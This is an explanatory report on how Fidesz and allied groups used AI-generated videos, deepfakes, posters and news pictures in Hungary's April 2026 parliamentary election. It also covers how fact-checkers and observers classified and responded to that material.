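# AI-generated disinformation in Hungary's April 2026 parliamentary election

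## What happened in the election, and what counts as AI-generated disinformation?

Hungary elected a new parliament on 12 April 2026. Viktor Orbán, prime minister since 2010, lost by a wide margin to Péter Magyar, who had belonged to Orbán's camp until two years earlier. In the year before the vote, Orbán's party, Fidesz, and groups allied with it regularly published videos and pictures made with generative artificial intelligence (AI), software that produces images, video, speech or text on request. Some attributed invented words to an opponent. Many others showed staged scenes of war, conscription and foreign control, with little attempt to pass them off as real footage. Even observers who agree on what those clips showed disagree on whether to call them disinformation.

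### The parties and the result

Orbán first governed from 1998 to 2002 and returned to office in 2010. For most of the next sixteen years Fidesz and its small partner, the Christian Democratic People's Party (KDNP), held two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution alone. Hispán (2026), in *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary*, described how they used that power to redraw the electoral system and to choose the leading figures of the courts, the audit office and the media regulator. Pablo Hispán led the observers from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. He is a Spanish conservative from the same European party family as Magyar's Tisza, which is worth knowing, although the wider observer mission was hardly kinder to the government. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), which the mission issued the day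 after the vote, found that candidates could campaign freely but that there was "no level playing field". (ODIHR is the election-observing office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.)

Magyar was a little-known Fidesz insider and the ex-husband of Judit Varga, Orbán's former justice minister. He broke with the party in February 2024, after news that Hungary's president had pardoned a man convicted in a child-abuse case and that Varga had countersigned the pardon. He took over an obscure party, Tisza (short for Respect and Freedom), and won nearly 30 per cent of the vote in the European election that June. By January 2026 Tisza led the polls by ten to twelve points, according to *New Tricks and AI Tools in Hungary’s High-Stakes Election* (Szelényi, 2026). Zsuzsanna Szelényi is a former member of parliament who endorsed Magyar. Pollsters close to the government had Fidesz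 ahead.

Fidesz campaigned on the war in Ukraine. It told voters that Tisza, the European Union and Kyiv would together drag Hungary into the fighting and send Hungarians' money to Ukraine, and that only Orbán could keep the country out of the war. ODIHR noted that at a mass rally on 15 March, Orbán used the word "war" twenty times and told the crowd it had to choose "me or Zelenskyy". Tisza promised a "regime change" that would end corruption, improve public services and return state institutions to neutral hands. Magyar toured the country for months and spoke for the party almost alone, which ODIHR said made Tisza harder for journalists to scrutinise.

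Turnout reached 79.56 per cent. The previous high since the end of communism was 70.5 per cent in 2002, according to the turnout series in *Parliamentary Elections in Hungary* (2026) by KSH, the national statistical office. Each voter living in Hungary casts two votes, one for a local candidate and one for a national party list, and press accounts mix the two sets of percentages.

| Party | Constituency vote | Party-list vote | Seats (constituency + list) |
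|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 55.3% | 53.2% | 141 (96 + 45) |
| Fidesz–KDNP | 36.7% | 38.6% | 52 (10 + 42) |
| Mi Hazánk (far right) | 5.7% | 5.6% | 6 (0 + 6) |

The list shares and seat counts are the National Election Office's figures, as Hispán reports them. Fidesz did better on the lists largely because Hungarians without an address in the country vote by post and only for a list, and about 84 per cent of those ballots went to Fidesz. The electoral system magnifies a lead. Tisza won 71 per cent of the seats with roughly 55 per cent of the vote because it came first in 96 of the 106 constituencies. Szelényi had cited modelling in which an opposition party might need around that share of the vote for a bare majority. Orbán conceded the same night, and parliament elected Magyar prime minister on 9 May. Hispán's account of why Tisza won starts with prices, living standards and public services.

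### The media system Fidesz built

Most AI clips appeared on social media, but they repeated stories that voters also saw on television, on billboards and in the post. ODIHR found that the government received about 43 per cent of the airtime in news programmes on M1, the public broadcaster's news channel, and Fidesz another 22 per cent, mostly in a neutral or positive tone. Tisza received 29 per cent, and its coverage was predominantly negative. The private channel TV2 gave the government and Fidesz a combined 72 per cent, and Hír TV gave them 80 per cent. Hír TV belongs to the Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA in Hungarian), which received more than 400 outlets from pro-government owners in 2018. Two other private channels, RTL and ATV, were broadly balanced, so voters could find another view with some effort.

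Public money supported much of this. According to Szelényi, the National Communication Office, a body under a minister in Orbán's office, has spent €4 billion on communication campaigns since 2015. The office also controlled the advertising budgets of about 1,500 state institutions.

Online, the main producer was Megafon, a group that trains and promotes pro-government influencers. It reportedly had €14.5 million to spend in 2024, allegedly from public funds. There were also several proxy organisations, meaning formally separate groups that spread a party's messages. One of them, the National Resistance Movement (NEM, from its Hungarian name), published the most widely viewed AI videos. NEM had little independence from Fidesz. One of its founders, Gábor Szűcs, stood on the Fidesz party list, according to EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a brief for journalists and policymakers from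 shortly before the vote. It is much less clear who funded NEM.

Orbán also founded two networks of online supporters in 2025, the Digital Civic Circles and the Warriors' Club (also translated as "Fight Club"). Their members shared and commented on party material. This activity became more valuable after Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU that autumn.

### Who kept watch

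Much of the evidence on the campaign's AI content comes from a few organisations whose funding was a campaign issue. Lakmusz, an independent Hungarian fact-checking site, monitored the campaign weekly. It started in 2022 with EU co-funding, as part of the Hungarian branch of the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers that the European Commission set up and finances. EDMO published the brief based on Lakmusz's work. Political Capital, a Budapest research institute, belongs to the same branch and otherwise gets its funding from grants and commissioned research. It studied the AI videos and commissioned a survey on them. It also helped compile a civil assessment of the whole election with the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, Mérték Media Monitor and others. That assessment draws on hundreds of observers, vote counters, journalists and citizens, Daily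 News Hungary (2026) reported.

The Commission was one of Fidesz's main targets, so the government could easily answer fact-checks by pointing to the Commission's funding. In February 2026 the Sovereignty Protection Office, a state body that Orbán's majority had created in 2023 to look for foreign influence, accused two groups "largely financed by the European Commission" of trying to sway the vote. The funding is a fair reason to check which claims Lakmusz chooses to examine. It fact-checked Tisza too, and found for instance that the party's programme misused price statistics to show some products costing 15 to 24 times as much as in 2010. The funding matters less in individual cases, since anyone can compare a doctored clip with the original recording.

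### AI content and disinformation

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to mislead. Without that intent, it is usually called misinformation. Both terms apply whether or not the content was made with AI. In Hungary, content was often AI-generated or false, but not both.

In October 2025, Balázs Orbán, Fidesz's campaign director and no relative of the prime minister, posted a realistic AI video of Magyar describing Tisza's supposed pension policy in words he had never spoken. The video was a deepfake, meaning video, image or audio made or altered with AI that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not.

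A NEM clip from the summer of 2025, by contrast, shows Magyar floating down the Tisza in a plastic bathtub with the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The clip is entirely AI-generated and clearly insulting, but it does not present the trip as real.

That same October, Fidesz's youth wing deceived people without using AI. It circulated a real recording of Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, a Tisza politician, saying that "we should reintroduce mandatory military service". The editors had cut the start of the sentence, in which he said that Hungary's situation did not call for it. Real footage made misleading by cutting, splicing or a false caption is called a cheapfake. The quotation also appeared in an official government pamphlet for pensioners, and NEM later used the edited clip in an AI video in which Magyar and Ruszin-Szendi break into a young couple's home and force the man into the army.

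The two best-known clips of the campaign are hard to classify. In one, a little girl waits for her father while his captors execute him in a war. In the other, the Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, telephones Magyar and orders him, in Hungarian, to send money to Ukraine. EDMO explained that Lakmusz chose not to fact-check either clip because viewers could easily recognise them as AI, which left them little power to deceive. Hispán argued instead that an AI label did not remove the manipulative effect of a video presented as evidence of the opposition's plans.

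Both positions seem right, but about different things. The picture probably fooled few people. But there was no public evidence for the claim behind it, that a Tisza government would take Hungary to war or take orders from Brussels, and a viewer can believe that claim while knowing the scene is artificial. Whether the soldier clip counts as disinformation therefore depends on what its makers believed about Tisza, which we can't determine from the clip alone.

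EDMO describes the two clips as unlabelled, but ODIHR found AI marks on both in posts on the official pages of Fidesz and Orbán. More than one account posted the clips, so some copies may have been marked and others not.

### Obvious and hidden, promotional and derogatory

A better vocabulary for such cases comes from outside Hungary. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around those countries' 2024 elections, among them fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. They sorted AI portrayals of candidates and events by two questions: whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden, and whether the portrayal promotes its subject or runs it down. That gives four types:

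- "Soft fakes" are obvious and promotional, such as a cloned voice of a candidate singing.
- "Auth fakes" are hidden and promotional. The candidate authorises them, for example a speech dubbed into other languages.
- "Deep roasts" are obvious and derogatory, like a face-swap that puts opposition leaders into a film scene about failure.
- "Deepfakes", in this scheme, are only the hidden and derogatory kind.

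The last definition is narrower than the ordinary one, which counts a video of Magyar saying invented things as a deepfake even if it is labelled. The ordinary definition works better for Hungary because a label could appear on one post and be missing from the next.

The finding most relevant to Hungary is that Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious on purpose, because this lowered the legal and reputational risk without making the content much less persuasive. One consultant, who had deliberately made a politician's image cartoonish, told the researchers, "The messaging that you wanted to deliver, you have delivered that." An obvious fake is therefore not necessarily a failed attempt at a convincing one.

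The pension video fits the deepfake category, and the bathtub example fits the deep roast category. The soldier clip fits neither. Daepp and colleagues describe obvious AI content as humorous, flattering or satirical, and a staged execution is none of these. Their scheme did not really provide for content that is obviously AI-generated but serious.

Whether a video is obviously AI-generated also depends on the viewer. László Palkovics, the government's commissioner for AI, defended the videos in 2025 by saying everyone could see they were AI-generated. Telex's *Fidesz and AI*, a critical commentary from an independent news site, replied that the comments under the clips proved otherwise. The comments do show that some people were fooled, but not how many.

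### From the first clips to polling day

- 2023: the government and its allies start to post AI images, which Telex remembered as funny and harmless.
- Spring and summer 2025: output rises sharply. An administrator of the Warriors' Club posts a video of Ukrainian soldiers dragging a man from his family and beating him to death, and NEM buys tens of millions of views on Facebook.
- September 2025: a pro-government outlet publishes a 600-page document as Tisza's programme. Tisza disowns it at once, and Szelényi saw credible signs that AI wrote it.
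- October 2025: Meta's advertising ban begins on the 6th. The cut recording of Ruszin-Szendi and the pension deepfake both appear this month.
- 13 January 2026: Hungary's president calls the election.
- Early February 2026: the von der Leyen telephone video is running as a paid advertisement by the 6th.
- By 20 February 2026: Fidesz has posted the soldier video, which EDMO dates to January. On the 20th Lakmusz reports that smaller Facebook pages are advertising similar war videos to voters in the justice minister's constituency. The official campaign opens on the 21st, and on the 23rd someone complains to EU authorities about the soldier video.
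- March 2026: investigative reporters and the *Financial Times* describe Russian plans to help Orbán. After Hungarian authorities stop a Ukrainian van carrying cash and gold, the pro-government outlet Ripost runs an AI-generated picture that inflates the haul.
- 12 April 2026: polling day.

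## What did the AI videos made for Fidesz show?

The AI videos repeated a few claims that Fidesz was also making in speeches and on posters. *Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026), a study for Political Capital, grouped the videos that had reached many people or caused a public argument by message. The messages were that only Fidesz could keep Hungary out of the war, that Magyar served Brussels and Kyiv, that Tisza would cut pensions, raise taxes and bring back conscription, and that Magyar was mentally unfit.

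The table lists the main clips in order of publication. The counts in its last row date from 10 March 2026.

| Date | Publisher | Scene | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Oct 2025 | NEM | Cartoon about Tisza's alleged domestic plans | 28 million |
| 11 Oct 2025 | Viktor Orbán | Zelensky advertises Tisza's mobile app | 1.2 million |
| 13 Oct 2025 | Fidesz parliamentary group | Magyar smashes a cardboard Orbán | 239,000 |
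| 17 Oct 2025 | NEM | Magyar in a straitjacket | 7.4 million |
| 28 Oct 2025 | Balázs Orbán | Magyar talks about cutting pensions | 500,000 |
| 31 Oct 2025 | NEM | Magyar and Ruszin-Szendi force a man into the army | 10 million |
| 6 Nov 2025 | NEM | Zelensky tracks users of the Tisza app | 10 million |
| 28 Nov 2025 | NEM | Von der Leyen tells Magyar where to drive | 9.2 million |
| Dec 2025 | NEM | "Tisza Santa Claus" | 17 million |
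| 4 Feb 2026 | Viktor Orbán; NEM | Von der Leyen telephones Magyar | 1.8 million; 3.7 million |
| 18 and 19 Feb 2026 | Fidesz Budapest; Fidesz | A soldier's execution | 700,000; 818,000 |

NEM's seven posts account for about 85 million of the roughly 91 million plays. These counts are a poor guide to which videos people liked, because NEM paid Facebook to promote all its AI videos. The French news agency AFP reported in November 2025 that NEM was attacking Magyar with unlabelled AI videos.

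### Plays and people

Each of the 28 million plays is one start of a video. Facebook usually starts videos automatically as a user scrolls, and someone who comes across the same clip five times can add five plays, whereas reach counts each account once. Hungary has fewer than ten million inhabitants and about 8.1 million registered voters, so the plays can't all come from different Hungarians.

NEM promoted the cartoon with six advertisements, each of which reached between 600,000 and one million users. The combined audience could be close to one million if mostly the same people saw all six, or between 3.6 and 6 million if no one saw more than one.

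The Santa Claus video allows a better estimate of the cartoon's audience. Demény and colleagues report that the Santa Claus advertisements together reached at least 1.9 million different users, against 17 million plays, or about nine plays per user. At the same ratio, the cartoon would have reached around three million accounts, equivalent to more than a third of the electorate. This is a rough calculation, because the 1.9 million is a minimum and leaves out people who saw the video without an advertisement. Neither plays nor reach measures how long people watched.

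### War

The best-known clip lasts 33 seconds. A little girl asks her mother when her father will come home, and the mother, in tears, promises it will be soon. The clip cuts to the father at the front, kneeling blindfolded in the mud in Hungarian uniform. One of his captors shoots him in the head. A narrator then tells viewers not to let others decide their families' fate, gives the date of the election and calls Fidesz "the safe choice".

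Sources disagree about when the execution video appeared. EDMO's brief gives January, and Lakmusz's *A mysterious page that flooded Facebook with ads* (2026) gives 18 January, but the month is almost certainly a mistake for February. Demény and colleagues date the Budapest branch's post to 18 February and the national party's to 19 February. Eurochild's *AI war video in Hungary’s campaign sparks child rights concerns* (2026) also gives 18 February, and Magyar protested on 19 February, according to Reuters' *Hungary opposition condemns Fidesz election video with fictitious execution scene* (2026). Reuters also confirmed that the makers had used Google's AI models.

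The reports about labels may conflict because Fidesz added its admission of AI use after the first post. *AI videos fuel rhetoric as Orbán bids for four more years*, a BBC report by Kansara and Pálfi, quoted a Fidesz text that said, "The video is an AI video, but the war is really horrible." The text also claimed that Magyar did not want people to see the clip, a claim Fidesz could hardly have made before he objected.

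Similar videos had appeared before the execution video. In 2025 Orbán's social media accounts carried an AI video of Hungarian soldiers leaving for Ukraine and coming home in coffins. AFP found that it also ran as a Facebook advertisement and on state television while the government was holding a postal vote on Ukraine's EU membership. Telex saw another clip in the Warriors' Club, with Orbán speaking over pictures of dead and bleeding Hungarian soldiers.

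An anonymous Facebook page called "Not our war" told the same kind of story at greater length. It posted its first video on 3 January 2026, more than six weeks before the execution clip, and had published twelve different videos by 20 February. In one, a bridegroom puts on his ring, and the video cuts to him setting off a hand grenade at the front. His widow mourns him in the church where they married. In another, soldiers take a frightened man away from his pregnant partner, who later stands at his grave with the baby. A third follows a boy from his school graduation to his funeral, with the same white roses at both.

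None of these clips names a party or mentions Hungarian troops in Ukraine, and the page had no official tie to Fidesz. But the page's name was also the slogan of an anti-conscription petition by Fidelitas, Fidesz's youth wing. One of the page's later videos also ended with the same two sentences about war and risk as Fidesz's execution clip. Lakmusz counted 793,500 plays for the page by 20 February. A similar page, "Not Our Path", also spread war videos. It is still not known who ran the two pages.

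### The argument behind the execution video

A viewer who saw only the 33 seconds would learn that war kills fathers, which nobody in the campaign disputed. The political argument was mostly in the text that Fidesz posted with it. Demény and colleagues reconstructed it as a chain:

1. Magyar has made a deal with Manfred Weber, the German politician who leads the European People's Party, Tisza's political family in the EU.
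2. Brussels is preparing to escalate the war and wants to send troops.
3. Magyar cannot say no to the EU.
4. A Tisza government would therefore send Hungarian soldiers to Ukraine to fight and die.
5. Fidesz will prevent this, so a vote for Fidesz is the safe choice.

The deal with Weber is based on a real connection, since Tisza belongs to Weber's party family. Several Fidesz politicians exaggerated this connection in March by claiming that Weber had "admitted" to fighting on Ukraine's front line together with Magyar. EDMO explained that they had joined two separate parts of a speech. Weber first said that the EU was on Ukraine's side, and later spoke of Magyar in connection with a fight against right-wing populism and extremism.

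Fidesz supported the claim about troops in a similar way. In February the foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, accused NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, of a "pro-war" statement about troops on the ground, jets in the air and ships on the Black Sea. Szijjártó had pasted together sentences from different parts of Rutte's speech. Rutte was describing peacekeeping missions that individual allies, rather than "Brussels", had offered to send if Russia and Ukraine reached a peace agreement.

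The weakest step in the argument is the claim that Magyar could not refuse to send troops to Ukraine. Tisza's manifesto ruled out sending them, and the EU has no power to order a member state's army abroad. A defender of Fidesz could fairly reply that parties break promises and that Brussels can pressure governments in other ways. That might justify some worry about how independent Magyar would be, but it is far from enough to support the scene of a Hungarian soldier kneeling in the mud.

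The closing appeal not to take risks made these gaps less important. It could persuade voters who thought it merely possible that Tisza would send soldiers to Ukraine, if they found the scene so horrible that even a small chance seemed too much. Many Fidesz voters already saw war as more than a possibility. In a survey by the 21 Research Centre, which Reuters reported on 19 February, 57 per cent of them thought that a Tisza government would lead Hungary into the war, compared with 23 per cent of all voters and practically no Tisza voters. The results came out one day after the video, so they are better evidence of the audience it addressed than of any effect it had.

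### Magyar as a servant of Brussels and Kyiv

Fidesz built a campaign, online and on the street, around the slogan "He cannot say no to them". In the telephone video, which was part of this campaign, von der Leyen stands at a window with a red telephone during a thunderstorm. She demands money, and the AI-generated Magyar replies that they must win the election first and that everything will be possible afterwards. A narrator ends the video with the slogan.

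Orbán posted the clip on 4 February. "For now, this is only the work of artificial intelligence," he wrote in the caption, as quoted in Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with AI video*, before warning that it could become reality after a "bad decision" on 12 April. His post reached 1.8 million plays. NEM posted the same clip a few hours later and reached 3.7 million plays. Kansara and Pálfi found that NEM did not disclose the use of AI.

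By 6 February Orbán's copy had more than 1.5 million views, according to the OECD's *Hungarian PM Posts AI-Generated Deepfake Video, Prompting EU Warning* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The European Commission criticised the use of AI as misleading and urged Orbán to respect fair political communication.

After the election, Political Capital argued in EDMO's *Hungary's 2026 election* that Fidesz had used AI to make its messages look more credible and realistic. The execution clip fits that description better than the telephone call does. The call, with its storm and red telephone, looks like a scene from a comic-book film, and Demény and colleagues noted that it was not meant to appear realistic. Here, Fidesz used AI to illustrate a slogan quickly and memorably.

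Magyar had already appeared as von der Leyen's puppet in the government's campaign for a "national consultation", a questionnaire it sends to citizens. NEM used the same idea in a video on 28 November 2025. Magyar drives a car while von der Leyen, in the passenger seat, tells him to steer towards war, Brussels and higher taxes.

The videos about Zelensky started instead from two data leaks or thefts in the autumn of 2025, which affected Tisza's mobile app for its supporters. According to the later Hungarian edition of Political Capital's study, Fidesz used these incidents to develop the story that Ukrainians had built the app and that users' data had ended up with Ukraine's leaders. On 11 October Orbán posted a mock advertisement under the words "Tiszafon. Made in Ukraine." In it, Zelensky presents the app and promises that everyone's data is safe with him in Kyiv. NEM's version of 6 November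 is more threatening and shows Zelensky following the movements of the app's users live. Tisza's supporters had a real reason to worry about their data, and the videos linked that worry to Zelensky, whom the campaign already treated as an enemy.

### Taxes, Santa Claus and conscription

During the autumn, Fidesz mainly attacked tax, pension and military service plans that it attributed to Tisza. Much of this came from the 600-page document that Tisza disowned. According to Magyar, a first-instance court in Budapest later ruled that the document had no connection to Tisza (Daily News Hungary, *Court ruling deals further blow to Fidesz campaign, Tisza leader Magyar claims*).

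NEM turned these alleged plans into light entertainment. Its cartoon of 10 October was in a style new to Hungarian political AI videos, and Demény and colleagues thought the style and the advertising had helped it reach 28 million plays. In the Christmas video, a "Tisza Santa Claus" visits a family and leaves harmful presents for every generation.

Some of NEM's material was less clearly fictional. Its bathtub video of Magyar, a joke posted on Facebook, also contained a street interview about the tax increase that Tisza supposedly planned. The reporter, the interviewee and the place were all AI-generated. Hungary's public broadcaster showed the interview in a news programme in September 2025 without telling viewers it was made with AI, according to Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up*.

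The enlistment video was more elaborate, because it combined AI scenes with the shortened recording of Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, Tisza's defence expert and a former chief of the Hungarian General Staff. In the full recording, he said that the situation in Hungary today was "not such that, in optimal circumstances, we should reintroduce mandatory military service". Fidelitas had cut the word "not", which negates everything after it.

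Fidelitas put the clip on the website for the petition it launched on 13 October. On 31 October, NEM inserted it into the video of the two politicians breaking into a couple's home. The break-in showed viewers what conscription might feel like, and the recorded clip seemed to prove that Tisza wanted conscription.

This combination is harder to guard against than a video made entirely with AI. A careful viewer would probably recognise the break-in as artificial, but could then take the recording as solid evidence because the voice and face in it really are Ruszin-Szendi's. An AI label on the video would be accurate but would not correct the quotation, which is misleading because half a sentence is missing.

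### The pension deepfake

On 28 October 2025, Balázs Orbán posted a 38-second video on Facebook in which Magyar stands at a lectern and seems to say that the pension system is too generous and that some pensions need to be taxed. Komuves (2025) noted the next day, in the Reuters report *Hungary's opposition leader to file criminal complaint over alleged deepfake video*, that the post had no AI label.

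The video used AI to show Magyar saying sentences that other people had spoken. The English edition of Political Capital's study describes these people as associated with Tisza, while the later Hungarian edition says they were at most loosely connected to it. This difference affects how misleading the video was. If senior Tisza politicians had made the remarks, the video would have attributed real party views to the wrong person. If the speakers were on the fringe of the party or outside it, the video invented a party policy as well as a speech by Magyar.

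Magyar announced a criminal complaint and called the video defamatory. Balázs Orbán did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, but wrote on Facebook that Magyar wanted to "silence those who uncover their real intentions". His post defended Fidesz's view of Tisza's plans but did not address whether Magyar had said the words in the video.

Pensions were an obvious subject for such a video because a threat to them could worry older voters, the group Fidesz most needed to keep. Kansara and Pálfi cite a Medián poll in which nearly half of people over 65 supported Fidesz, while Tisza was strongest among those under 40.

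The clip got half a million plays, which is few by NEM's standards, but it is the clearest case of a deepfake in the campaign, and Fidesz politicians used the method again. In February 2026 pro-government media distorted a remark by István Kapitány, another Tisza politician, so that the party seemed to be hiding its programme on purpose. Balázs Hidvéghi of Fidesz then published an AI video in which Kapitány spoke the distorted sentence. EDMO found an inconspicuous AI label on that one. In both cases, moving the false attribution from text to video made it more persuasive in form, because people who might doubt a written quotation seem to hear the words for themselves.

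### Magyar's state of mind

Fidesz and the media close to it also portrayed Magyar as a delusional, compulsive liar with a violent temper. Magyar took a life-size cardboard figure of Viktor Orbán on stage at some rallies. In October 2025 someone used AI to extend a recording of one of these rallies so that Magyar appears to smash the figure in a rage.

Balázs Németh, the spokesman of the Fidesz parliamentary group, first showed the clip on *Warriors' Hour*, his daily interview programme, during a conversation with a journalist from the pro-government channel Hír TV. He told viewers beforehand that AI had generated it. The parliamentary group then posted an excerpt on Facebook without that announcement, adding only that Magyar's nerves were wearing thin. According to Telex, this edit makes Németh and his guest seem to be discussing a real event.

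Four days later NEM published a cruder attack video, which shows Magyar in a straitjacket in a psychiatric isolation room, muttering to himself. Demény and colleagues called it dehumanising. It had about thirty times as many plays as the cardboard clip, although the clip was much better suited to deceiving people.

NEM had already mocked Magyar in the summer of 2025, showing him as Barbie's companion Ken and waving a Pride flag beside two other opposition politicians. Máté Kocsis, the leader of the Fidesz parliamentary group, posted one clip in which Magyar admires himself in a pocket mirror while Budapest's airport collapses behind him, and another in which he laughs as he cuts through the fence on the Serbian border. Telex argued that the makers of the fence video could be satisfied if viewers believed it, if people who had not seen it heard that there was a video of Magyar cutting the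 fence, or if viewers knew it was fake but still felt that this was just the sort of thing he would do. This plausibly explains why so little of the material needed to look real.

### Fidesz's defence and Magyar's reply

According to AFP, the government's general position was that AI content is acceptable if its makers label it properly. But AFP found several realistic pictures and videos without clear labels on the accounts of Orbán and people close to him. Even when they used a label, it could be hard to see. In the autumn of 2025 Balázs Orbán posted a realistic clip of a Tisza activist sending people to Fidesz's stall. When Telex asked about the missing label, his office sent a screenshot of one that was visible in Facebook's mobile app but not in a web browser. Gergely Gulyás, the minister who ran the prime minister's office, shared a clip of Magyar raging at a computer that had the words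 "AI-generated video" in the picture itself.

When critics attacked the videos' content, Fidesz usually defended the message. Asked about the execution video, Gulyás said the war in Ukraine killed or seriously injured more than a thousand people a day. "What we see is the reality of the war," he said. Tamás Menczer, the communications director of Fidesz–KDNP, answered that Hungarians could die if Tisza won, because Tisza supported the war and sending money. Neither disputed that the scene was artificial. In the summer of 2025, the Government Information Centre had also defended the message of the Warriors' Club video in which Ukrainian soldiers beat a man to death. It told Telex it was glad someone had made the video, and that Hungary owed it to József Sebestyén, a Hungarian man who it said had died during forced conscription in Ukraine.

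Gulyás was right that the war was horrific, but this is not evidence that Tisza would send Hungarians to fight in it. Menczer addressed that point, but he moved from money to soldiers without explaining how one would lead to the other. Tisza said it would send neither weapons nor troops.

Some people on the government's side were uneasy about the practice. László Palkovics, the AI commissioner who said everyone could recognise the videos, also asked for a code of ethics and a law to restrict political uses of AI before the election. He later told AFP it would be advisable not to use AI content to influence voters. Németh complained on his programme in the summer about a flood of ever more brutal and believable AI propaganda, a few months before he showed the cardboard clip there.

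Magyar called the execution video "sickening, unforgivable and deeply outrageous". He demanded that Fidesz delete it and apologise, and told Orbán that silence was complicity, according to Daily News Hungary's *Orbán’s Fidesz under fire over sickening AI campaign video*. He objected mainly to Fidesz using children, executions and fear to win votes, an objection that would have applied equally to a film with actors. Eurochild, a children's rights network, warned that the clip could cause children lasting fear and anxiety.

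Magyar treated the telephone video more as a fraud. He called Orbán a "petty fraudster", announced legal action and suggested that Orbán record an "original version" with Vladimir Putin on the line. His response was stricter than the rule he had given AFP a few months earlier, that clearly visible AI was acceptable and anything else could amount to election fraud. Orbán's copy, which had a caption about artificial intelligence, arguably met that rule, but NEM's did not.

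## How was AI used in posters, news pictures and a forged party programme?

The claims in the AI videos also appeared on posters, in news reports and in print. Posters reach people who don't use Facebook, and a picture in a news report carries a journalist's authority. *AI-alapú manipuláció* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026), the Hungarian edition of Political Capital's study, found that political AI images featured prominently on the Facebook pages of government-controlled media. The largest forgery was a 600-page economic programme falsely attributed to Tisza. A pro-government tabloid then printed a special edition for every household in the country about Tisza's supposed plans.

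### The comic and the billboards

Shortly before the election, Fidesz produced a comic book in which Magyar pretends to stand with ordinary Hungarians while secretly working for Ursula von der Leyen. The party advertised it on billboards and at bus stops alongside its other campaign material, according to Global Voices' *Heavy use of AI increases tensions in Hungary's upcoming election* (2026). One photograph shows posters titled "I, The Two-Faced" at a Budapest bus stop. According to the caption, the posters were made with AI from the comic, but it is unclear whether Fidesz also used AI to draw the comic.

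Global Voices says Fidesz produced the comic but does not identify who paid for the poster space. This matters because public money paid for much of the other outdoor advertising against Magyar and Zelensky. Kyiv Post's *Orban Fuels Anti-Ukraine Mood Ahead of Hungarian Vote*, an AFP report, describes taxpayer-funded billboards that had attacked Zelensky for the past year. One shows Magyar and Zelensky flushing cash down a golden toilet.

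Other posters were simpler. Kansara and Pálfi saw some that showed Zelensky and Magyar side by side under the words "They are dangerous!" Lakmusz's *A van full of cash and a little help from the Russians* quotes billboards that urged Hungarians not to let Zelensky "have the last laugh". Lakmusz noted that Zelensky had taken over as chief enemy from George Soros, the Hungarian-born financier whom earlier Fidesz campaigns attacked.

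None of these reports identifies the Zelensky billboards as AI-made. Designers could have put two politicians' faces side by side with ordinary photo editing, and they could have made the toilet scene with either photo editing or AI. Only the comic posters have a reported link to AI. It probably made little difference to their credibility, since nobody takes a comic for a photograph, but it may have made them quicker and cheaper to produce.

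Posters had other advantages over a Facebook clip. People waiting for a bus see the same picture every day, whether or not they follow politics, and no comments appear underneath to contradict it. Posters also reach people who spend little time online, which was useful to Fidesz because older voters were its strongest group. But a poster has room for only a few words, and "They are dangerous!" makes sense mainly to someone who has already heard the accusation elsewhere.

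### The raid on the bank vans

On the morning of 5 March 2026, two armoured vans of Oschadbank, Ukraine's state savings bank, entered Hungary from Austria. Sources quoted in *Orbán's Dirty Raid* (Panyi, 2026) said tax and customs officers inspected the vans at the border, found their papers in order and let them continue. At 1 p.m., officers of Hungary's Counter-Terrorism Centre stopped the vans at a rest area on the M0, the Budapest ring road. Prosecutors later said the officers made the seven Ukrainians lie on the ground, handcuffed them and covered their eyes, according to Telex's *Former head of Hungary's Counterterrorism Center questioned as suspect* (2026).

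The vans carried 40 million US dollars, 35 million euros and 9 kilograms of gold, according to the National Tax and Customs Administration's *Press release of NTCA on money laundering* (2026). On 6 March the government posted a photograph of bundles of euro notes on its Facebook page, and Brussels Signal's *Hungarian seizure of Ukrainian cash and gold sparks money laundering allegations* (2026) reproduced it. The seven Ukrainians returned home that evening without charges.

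Pro-government media illustrated the story with AI-generated pictures of the arrest and of a van full of cash and gold bars. On 7 March the Hungarian fact-checking outlet Vastagbőr identified pictures in the tabloid Ripost as AI-generated (Krychkovska and Tyshchenko, 2026, *Russian propaganda spreads fake news about Ukrainian cash-in-transit guards, Hungarian factcheckers say*). Vastagbőr exposed the van pictures five weeks before the vote, although Veridica's *The Russian Playbook* (2026) places them in the final days before it.

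Kansara and Pálfi compared one pro-government outlet's pictures of the arrest with the government's own photographs and videos. The officers' uniforms and the Ukrainians' clothes were wrong. The outlet had presented the pictures as fact. Facebook's fact-checking partners labelled the post "partly false", which seems fair, because the arrest itself was real.

AFP found that the tabloids' pictures also exaggerated the amount of money and gold. Officially there were nine kilograms of gold, which takes up less than half a litre, so all the bars would have fitted in a small handbag. The cash was bulkier, but the authorities had real photographs of it. A newsroom that wanted an illustration before those photographs came out could have labelled it as one.

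Ripost's post also drew a suspicious 48,000 reactions, when the tabloid's posts usually got between 10 and 200. Vastagbőr estimated that 99 per cent came from automated accounts. It concluded that Russia was reusing profiles from its operations in Moldova, because most of the accounts had Romanian or Moldovan names. Lakmusz, however, described Scandinavian and Asian-sounding names on the widely shared posts about the raid. Both observations point to fake accounts, but names are weak evidence of who controls them. Later that month, Telex's *The troll farm at work* (2026) reported thousands of fake accounts liking Fidesz politicians' posts on another subject, so such amplification was not unique to the raid.

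Most of those 48,000 reactions are therefore not evidence of what Hungarians thought of the pictures. They could still have helped the post reach real readers, which is how Lakmusz explained the post's unusually large audience.

The more serious accusation was that the money might be meant for Tisza, which no picture of banknotes, real or AI-generated, could prove. Lakmusz reported that Austrian and Ukrainian authorities and banks had confirmed that such transports were routine. According to Telex, nobody had presented evidence of a link to Tisza by the end of June. By then, Hungary had returned the cargo, in early May, and prosecutors had questioned János Hajdu, the former head of the Counter-Terrorism Centre, as a suspect in the unlawful detention and mistreatment of the seven Ukrainians. He denied the accusations.

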